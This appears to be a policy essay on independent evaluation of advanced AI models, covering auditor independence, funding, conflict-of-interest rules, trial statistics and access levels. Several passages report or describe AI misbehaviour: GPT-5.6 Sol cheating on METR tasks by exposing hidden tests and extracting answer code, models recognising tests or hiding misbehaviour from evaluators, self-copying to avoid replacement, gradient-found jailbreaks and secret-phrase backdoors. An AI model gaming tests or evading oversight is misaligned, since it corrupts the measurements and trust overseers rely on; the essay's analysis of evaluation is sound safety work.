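Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

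The factories also cut their emissions, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that estimate, which shrinks by a third to a half when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

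The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, even with some rechecking. If auditors earned a higher fee but faced no rechecks, they could still take bribes. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that part.

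Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015, with software that picks the auditor so that neither the regulator nor the audit firms can. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the state still had not introduced the independent on-site rechecks. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie, which had funded the experiment, suspected a lack of staff and money or the influence of existing auditors. The 80% improvement may therefore not have lasted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked at the model but kept letting factories certify themselves.

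### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or even to pollution in other countries. AI evaluators are certainly not selling made-up results for a few hundred dollars. Many publish their work and would be ruined if someone caught them inventing a score. Any bias from developers' influence more likely affects which tests they run, how hard they push and how they phrase unwelcome findings. The Gujarat experiment does not show how large that bias might be.

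Evidence from Gujarat undermines the hope that qualifications will prevent misreporting. Auditors there had relevant degrees, official certification and a limit on how long they could stay with a client, but they still misreported. Some of the same firms did much better when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

Gujarat's remedy is harder to apply to AI than its diagnosis. Random assignment works when any auditor can do any job, and 42 audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat. AI has far fewer evaluators and they specialise, so a random draw might send biology experts to test a model for deception. The rechecks in Gujarat relied on a physical quantity that two teams could measure in the same way within a fortnight. In AI, a second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available. This would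 catch careless work and invented scores, but not a test that was too easy.

The factories also had little choice about being audited. The regulator could close a factory that filed no report, although about 30% of those in the study filed none in a given year. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. AI developers, by contrast, mostly take part by choice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they consider most informative. Developers would keep that control even if the payment arrangements changed. An evaluator such as METR, which already takes no fees from developers, would still need their permission to see the next model.

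### A common fund and a clearinghouse

By autumn 2026, developers were asking a few small nonprofit evaluators for much more help. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem, "as always, is money", because nobody had settled who would pay for the work.

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that the leading developers pay into a common fund. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in building general-purpose AI. At the time this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. It would also set minimum requirements for them, move them to a different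 company after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent nonprofit to run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems.

This would remove the direct payment from developer to assessor, which is probably the most important part of the Gujarat reform, but developers would still have some influence. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would bring the founders together and provide the first money, and the industry would help write the requirements for assessors. A developer that disliked an assessment could stop contributing. The fund would have only a few large contributors, so losing one would matter, and its managers might start choosing assessors who caused less trouble. Donations from philanthropists, which the plan allows, would reduce this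 risk. The contribution might also be hard to calculate, since the same data centre can train a model and run a search engine.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal gives the government a larger role. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, collect fees from developers and assign the auditors to audits. They prefer not to leave the whole job to an ordinary agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' expertise and their independence from party politics.

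The advantage of giving one body these three jobs is that an auditor that wanted more work would have to satisfy the clearinghouse, which would have no model to sell. But the fees would be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide would have the best reason to stay out. Without some pressure, such as Congress making the fees compulsory or customers demanding an assigned audit, the clearinghouse would mainly audit developers who were comfortable with being audited. A federal clearinghouse could also face the same political pressure that Garcia and Singh worry about at agencies. An administration that wanted a particular developer to do well could use control over accreditation, money and assignments to help it. The clearinghouse would also need enough accredited firms to choose from, and these do not yet appear to exist.

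American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, but the best-known independent crash tests come from the government and from an institute that insurers fund. Garcia and Singh are therefore only partly right that car buyers don't rely on the manufacturer's own safety assessment. Insurers have a reason to assess risks carefully, because they eventually lose money if they are too lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues on these grounds for making developers buy liability insurance, instead of letting them choose among licensed private auditors.

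Unlike with car crashes, insurers have almost no past claims from which to estimate the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe, and the worst cases would cost more than any insurer could pay. Koivula and Tlaie, who also see a place for insurance, acknowledge that AI risks may be global and would need strong liability laws. Insurance looks more promising for ordinary harms, such as a company's AI agent deleting a customer's files.

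### The accredited firms' case

Firms that already sell accredited audits argue that much of this has been solved. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord did not define who was qualified for this work, what independence required or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain if accreditation became a requirement.

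Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, and disclosure of any commercial relationship before the work begins. Another party should review the quality of the assessment, and the report should state what it left out. If a firm helped design a developer's safeguards, its own approval of them should not be enough. She accepts that assurance firms don't necessarily understand AI models and that people who test models don't necessarily know how to audit a company. She sees progress in a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter, which would at least keep pace with models better than an annual visit.

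Brown points out that accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for giving an independent opinion on things other than financial accounts. It requires the auditor to be independent and competent, and to judge a specific claim against suitable criteria. "The system is fair" is too vague to audit, but an auditor can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Brown worries that AI specialists will spend years reinventing rules on independence and evidence, and end up with weaker ones.

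The European Union has tried this approach in its Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms under rules that drew on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the large accountancy firms could check whether a platform had followed its procedures, but they had hardly any criteria for judging how its algorithms behaved, and each firm had to develop its own. Brown concludes that the framework worked and only the criteria were missing. For advanced AI models, though, the criteria are most of the problem. An auditor with excellent rules on evidence still needs to know what score on which test would make a model too dangerous to release. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, describes its members as already equipped to evaluate systems and interpret data, which is true for many systems but seems optimistic for advanced AI models.

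Desai's criticism of the accord is fair, and most of her proposed rules would improve on what evaluators do now, but the rules don't settle who should choose and pay the auditor. Accredited firms normally compete for clients, and a client that dislikes one firm's report can hire another next time. Large firms have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Gujarat did, which should make them more careful, although Arthur Andersen also had a lot to lose. Accredited firms could still accept assignments and fixed fees from a neutral body, but they would have to give up choosing their clients and setting their prices, and they have no commercial reason to volunteer for that.

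## Standards for methods and reports, 2025 to 2026

An evaluator without accreditation can earn trust by showing how it did the work. If it publishes its tasks, instructions and scoring rules, rivals can repeat the test and sceptical readers can look for mistakes. Most readers will do neither, but the chance that someone will gives the evaluator a good reason to be careful. From 2025, evaluators, academics, developers and governments wrote guidance on how to test models and what to report. Their advice overlaps a good deal on how to run a test, but much less on what developers owe evaluators.

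### What a report needs to include

A score alone is hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any of a test's hacking challenges on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt per challenge will report a success rate of about 10%. One who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%, because ten independent attempts all fail only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Both figures are correct. The lower one is closer to what an ordinary user would see, and the higher one matters more if the worry is an attacker who keeps trying.

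Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the model had, along with several other details.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version under test may differ from the one the public gets, even if the name is the same |
| Access | If the developer's filters were on, a refusal may hide an ability |
| Time | Some abilities appear only after days of adjusting the set-up |
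| Tools and budget | Models usually do better with good software and more computing |
| Number of trials | A few trials can easily miss a rare failure |
| Scoring | An automated grader makes mistakes, and someone has to decide whether cheating counts as success |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two models may be chance |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator may gain or lose from the result |
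| Redactions | The missing material might change the conclusion |

METR (2026) gave many of these details when it summarised its September test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It used five tasks and had access through an ordinary API for ten business days. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so. It did not check whether the model had good intentions or crossed any threshold in Anthropic's own policies. In a note at the top of the summary, METR disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. Readers can take this into account, but they would need to see the draft to know how much the editing mattered.

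METR also labels its reports by whether the developer took part. For example, its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the GPT-4.5 report as a partnership and the DeepSeek-R1 report as having no company involvement.

Redactions are harder to disclose, since a full description would reveal what was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on confidential information from four developers, opens with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. METR decided what counted as important, so readers have to rely on its judgement. It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a warning in the report.

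### How much 300 clean trials can show

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent deletes a user's files without permission. The evaluator gives the agent 300 tasks and sees no deletions. The agent may never do this, or it may do it too rarely to show up in 300 tasks.

If the agent fails on a fraction p of tasks and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so after 300 trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 30 such trials, they can say only that it is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same limits.

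These limits still allow many failures. If people gave the agent a million tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 unwanted deletions a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, while a single failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue in tests of AI models. An evaluator might reach 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the repeats add no information and the limit goes back to about 10%. Repeats are usually similar but not identical, so the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent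 ones, and the limit is between 5% and 6%.

Selective reporting does more damage. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1% and an evaluator runs ten batches of 300 trials. There is about a 40% chance that at least one batch will have no failures, so an evaluator who published only that batch could make the agent look safer than it is. Scientists often guard against this through preregistration, which means committing to a plan before collecting data. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies this to AI by recommending that evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft their report, before they start work on the model.

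To be fair to the model, evaluators normally adjust their instructions and settings to bring out its best performance, which is called capability elicitation. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will probably be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests looking closely at two to five questions, using 70–80% of the set for adjustments and saving 20–30% for the final score. This is sound advice, but it leaves few questions for scoring a small test. Of the 40 cybersecurity challenges that the American institute used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score.

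Errors in grading can weaken the result too. Many evaluators use another AI model as the grader because people are slow and costly. If the grader misses half of all failures, 300 trials with no detected failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%, not 1%. Evaluators can estimate how often the grader misses failures by having people grade a representative sample of the same answers.

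Even with a perfect grader, the limit applies only to tasks like the ones the evaluator chose, and 300 tidy programming exercises are poor evidence of what the agent would do on a company's messy shared drive. More trials don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Some models' reasoning includes remarks that they seem to be in a test, and the International Network wants evaluators to report such remarks alongside the results. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and researchers still don't have a good way to measure how often that happens.

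### AEF-1, condition by condition

*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025) is a standard that mainly addresses developers' control over evaluators, which can make even a perfectly designed test of little use. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). Because evaluators were largely writing rules for themselves, outsiders have good reason to look for gaps.

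AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as staff who work on the evaluation while employed by the developer or one of its direct competitors.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also summarises what evaluators need from the developer. They need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests. A budget that covered only one run of each question would presumably be too small, because evaluators could not fix a badly worded instruction and try again.

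AEF-1 also requires enough time for a thorough assessment. The time needed depends on the work. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which might be plenty for running five prepared tasks but far too little for designing new ones.

"Analytic autonomy" means that the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. A laboratory clearly lacks it if its contract lets the developer veto its report. The Opus 5.5 summary is a less clear case. Anthropic could edit it, so a strict reader might say that METR did not fully control the presentation.

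Finally, the evaluator has to be open about its methods. It can do most of this itself, although confidentiality terms may limit what it can publish. By contrast, it usually needs the developer's cooperation to get computing resources, time and access to unreleased models.

AEF-1's main limitation is that, as Adan and colleagues observe, it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to carry out an evaluation worth checking. The checklist also covers one evaluation at a time, so it may not show whether the evaluator could repeat the work on next year's model.

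Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili. The published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. Across the projects and joint tests, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing, funding or model access it needed had at most partial independence.

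The study relies on public documents and few cases, so it can't establish what Kenya's institute could have done alone. Still, its scoring rules usefully distinguish a philanthropic grant, which counts as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, from free computing, which gets only partial credit because the provider could withdraw it.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he notes that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months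 as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, while the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about this, so METR does not seem to have hidden it. In the other case, a researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and was credited on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

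AEF-1 is also weak on competitors. It prohibits a developer from controlling the evaluator of its own model, but does not expressly prohibit control by a rival, which might welcome a harsh report. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing product may join the discussion, but cannot vote on recommendations that affect it.

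None of this shows that anyone slanted a report. People who have worked at a developer may also be the best at testing its models, and in such a small field a long ban on former employees would exclude many of them. But disclosure takes very little effort. The forum could fix much of what Bak-Coleman objects to by asking about the past four years, current talks about jobs and donors' stakes in AI companies, and it has no obvious reason not to.

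He also worries about evaluators who hope to be invited to test the next model. Disclosing this interest would add little, because almost every evaluator that tests unreleased models has it.

### Guidance from academics, developers and governments

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach from AEF-1 by proposing that every evaluation include a short structured summary. The card would describe who the evaluators were, what they covered, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports examined for the paper left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access.

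An audit card requires only an honest account of the evaluation's conditions, whether or not they were good. An evaluator with three days and black-box access could complete one accurately but would struggle to meet AEF-1. This makes cards easier to adopt, and they would be useful even for a poor evaluation, because readers could see why it was poor. But a developer could keep offering three days and accept having that limit reported on the card.

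The developers' own guidance is more flexible than AEF-1. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes what its member companies do and recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". Outsiders can contribute when a developer measures a model's dangerous abilities and when it checks whether its safeguards are adequate. Flexibility is reasonable because a model that is plainly too weak to help with a cyberattack may not need an expensive outside cyber test. But the developer decides what is appropriate, whereas AEF-1 gives the evaluator authority over the scope and methods of its work.

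Some standards apply to reports by developers as well as outsiders. STREAM, to which METR staff also contributed, sets out what companies should share to show that their evaluations were rigorous. As of late 2025, it focused on chemical and biological weapons, where a company can't safely publish everything.

Governments have mostly written about the tests themselves. The International Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its guide is aimed at outside evaluators, particularly newcomers. Under its advice, evaluators should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, not just the average score, and note whether safeguards were on. They should also check that their results roughly match the developer's, because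 a company that hosts a model may run it in a compressed form that performs worse.

This advice would prevent many ordinary mistakes, and UK AISI expects the shared guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. However, the guide covers only existing tests that a computer can grade. It doesn't explain how to build new tests or interpret results, and it leaves out AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of what a model tends to do. These are among the hardest and most important parts of evaluating advanced models. The network refers readers to other sources for several of them and may cover them later.

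According to UK AISI, members also have not settled how much an evaluator should publish about tests of dangerous abilities. They debated how flexible a report template should be. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare, but it may not suit both a multiple-choice biology test and a month-long attempt to break a model's safeguards.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems private so that developers could not train their models on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved around 2%.

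The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. After critics pointed this out in January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians had not known about it. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

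No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But keeping the problems private was supposed to make such a promise unnecessary. Readers of the December announcement did not know they were relying on one, so even a correct score was less convincing than it appeared.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result doesn't prove cheating. OpenAI may have used more computing or better tools, the released model differed from the December one, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. It is impossible to say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

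### Anecdotes and missing controls

A badly designed experiment is unreliable even if its methods are fully disclosed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, criticised studies of scheming in AI models and compared them with research from the 1970s on whether apes could learn human language. Researchers who spent years with the apes tended to see sentences in the animals' signing. Herbert Terrace, who led a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, later studied recordings of the sessions and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers.

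Summerfield and colleagues thought some researchers studying AI models were making similar mistakes. In their view, these researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often had no clear hypothesis or control condition, and described models' behaviour in terms that suggested human motives.

Suppose a model copies itself to another computer in 5% of trials in which it learns that its developer will replace it, and also in 5% of trials in which nobody mentions a replacement. The threat of replacement then doesn't explain the copying, and the cause may be a confusing instruction about backups. A report could give the model version, the number of trials and the margin of error accurately and still lead readers to conclude that the model was trying to survive.

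The AISI researchers argued that claims about AI models scheming need better evidence, not that models can't scheme. Their criticism is more credible because AISI studies such risks itself and had worked with Apollo Research, which published one of the best-known scheming studies.

### When METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June that it had no robust measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had used its standard measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is based on how long it takes a person.

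METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model submitted code to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR noted that the wording of its instructions might also affect how often models cheat.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

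| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each of these ways of scoring cheating has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may give too low an estimate. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and there were few of these to begin with. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range.

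METR published all three estimates, although under its usual rule it would have published only 11.3 hours with the standard margin of error. Few readers would have complained about the single figure, but they would not have known how fragile it was. Publishing all three made the report more trustworthy, even though it made METR's method look worse.

It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. These grounds are reasonable but weaker for an outside evaluation, because the scores came from the developer and one can't tell from a trend whether a particular model has departed from it.

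OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, because it drew on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

The difficulty extended beyond one model. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

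GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents from its internal use of the model. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A well-behaved model and a model that is good at evading detection can produce the same test results. METR said that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

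## How much access an evaluation needs, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, before METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol, Casper and colleagues argued for giving evaluators deeper access because querying a model can reveal faults but can't show that it has none. Developers worry that deeper access would expose their trade secrets, private data and the models themselves. In 2026 several groups tried to define what access evaluators should get, and researchers began to measure how much extra access helps. It seems to help a great deal with some questions and very little with others.

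### What querying a model can miss

An evaluator might look for a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a bomb. With black-box access, the evaluator writes a prompt, reads the answer and tries again. With white-box access, the evaluator can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so a program uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, tests them and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a person would almost certainly never find them by hand.

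According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from methods like this, although the attackers could not see inside either model. They developed the prompts on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and the same prompts worked on the closed ones. Evaluators with black-box access can do the same, but it is a roundabout way to test a model that the developer could let them examine directly.

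White-box access also helps evaluators find abilities that safety training has hidden. Fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its training to refuse. A test that includes fine-tuning is therefore a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what customers could do if the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

Evaluators can also study a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an evaluator trying to show that it doesn't can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With access to the activations, the evaluator can train a probe, a small program that uses them to predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably doesn't represent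 the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is better evidence than the collected conversations, though the probe might have failed because it was too simple. A successful probe would show that the model has the information, but not that it uses it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, rate black-box access more highly than Casper and colleagues do. They consider it the minimum for a useful audit, because queries show how a particular system behaves in practice. The same queries also work on any model, however it was built, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more access. Casper and colleagues also think queries are useful, so the disagreement is mostly about how often queries are enough.

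### What developers stand to lose

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code than for weights and activations, because the code that runs a language model contains very little of what the model has learned.

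Leaks are a more serious objection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a file-sharing network. Black-box access also has risks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used ordinary interfaces to work out parts of a model's design, extract training data or train a cheaper model on its answers.

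One safeguard against leaks is remote access, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Evaluators could first practice on a mock version of the model. Casper and colleagues also suggest methods from other industries, such as having evaluators work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can also make evaluators liable for leaks. Employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since developers regularly recruit from one another.

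Some of these safeguards need more work. A remote interface that never releases the weights may still return enough internal values for someone to reconstruct the weights, so the developer has to review what each analysis would reveal. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined tested "secure enclaves", protected areas of a computer chip, as a way to keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. So far, the partners have tried this only on small systems that Anthropic does not offer to customers.

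Charnock and colleagues add that supervising outsiders takes up busy staff's time, and that an evaluator who works with several developers could carry know-how from one to another. The experience that lets an evaluator compare companies therefore also gives each company a reason to be careful. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these problems with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a staff member to coordinate the visit.

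### Model access, information and time

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3, each covering access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without training to refuse; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
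| AL2 | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible next words | Everything in AL1, plus tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Everything in AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

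The word probabilities in AL2 can save a lot of testing. For example, an agent might have a 0.2% chance of answering yes when asked whether to delete a backup. An evaluator who asked 300 times would have about a 55% chance of never seeing a yes (0.998^300), but would see the risk from the probabilities in a single query. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can word the same harmful plan in many ways.

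Information from the developer helps evaluators interpret their results. At the lowest level of disclosure, a developer might only confirm that its own results don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI has done for METR. Full reports and transcripts would let the evaluator check whether a reassuring score came from a weak model, a badly designed test or safety filters the developer had left on.

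Evaluators need enough time to use the other access they are given. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half of what AL1 requires. But longer testing may delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the released version.

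A developer that can't give evaluators more time can partly make up for it with better documents, which save them from working things out for themselves, and with word probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer queries. But Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, an evaluator may find this very hard to discover by querying the model, even if they can read all of the training data.

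Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to current "best practice" under the EU code and AL2 to the "state of the art", which they think leading developers could already provide. But AL1 requires at least four weeks of access, and evaluators often got one, so calling it current "best practice" makes ordinary practice sound better than it was. As far as they could tell from public documents, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a leading closed model.

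### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access levels describe what the evaluator received, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs), also from January 2026, describe how far readers can rely on the conclusion. At higher AALs, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. The dates and costs given for each level are the authors' rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon.

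| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access and some confidential information about one system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
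| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Unknown methods of evasion; sabotaged computer chips | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

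An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

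The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead people about the company's overall risk. The company may be using a more dangerous model internally, or may loosen a safety filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out as part of an agent with many tools. The company may also protect its model weights poorly, even if its public service is secure.

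Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time, and most outside testing fell short of it. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

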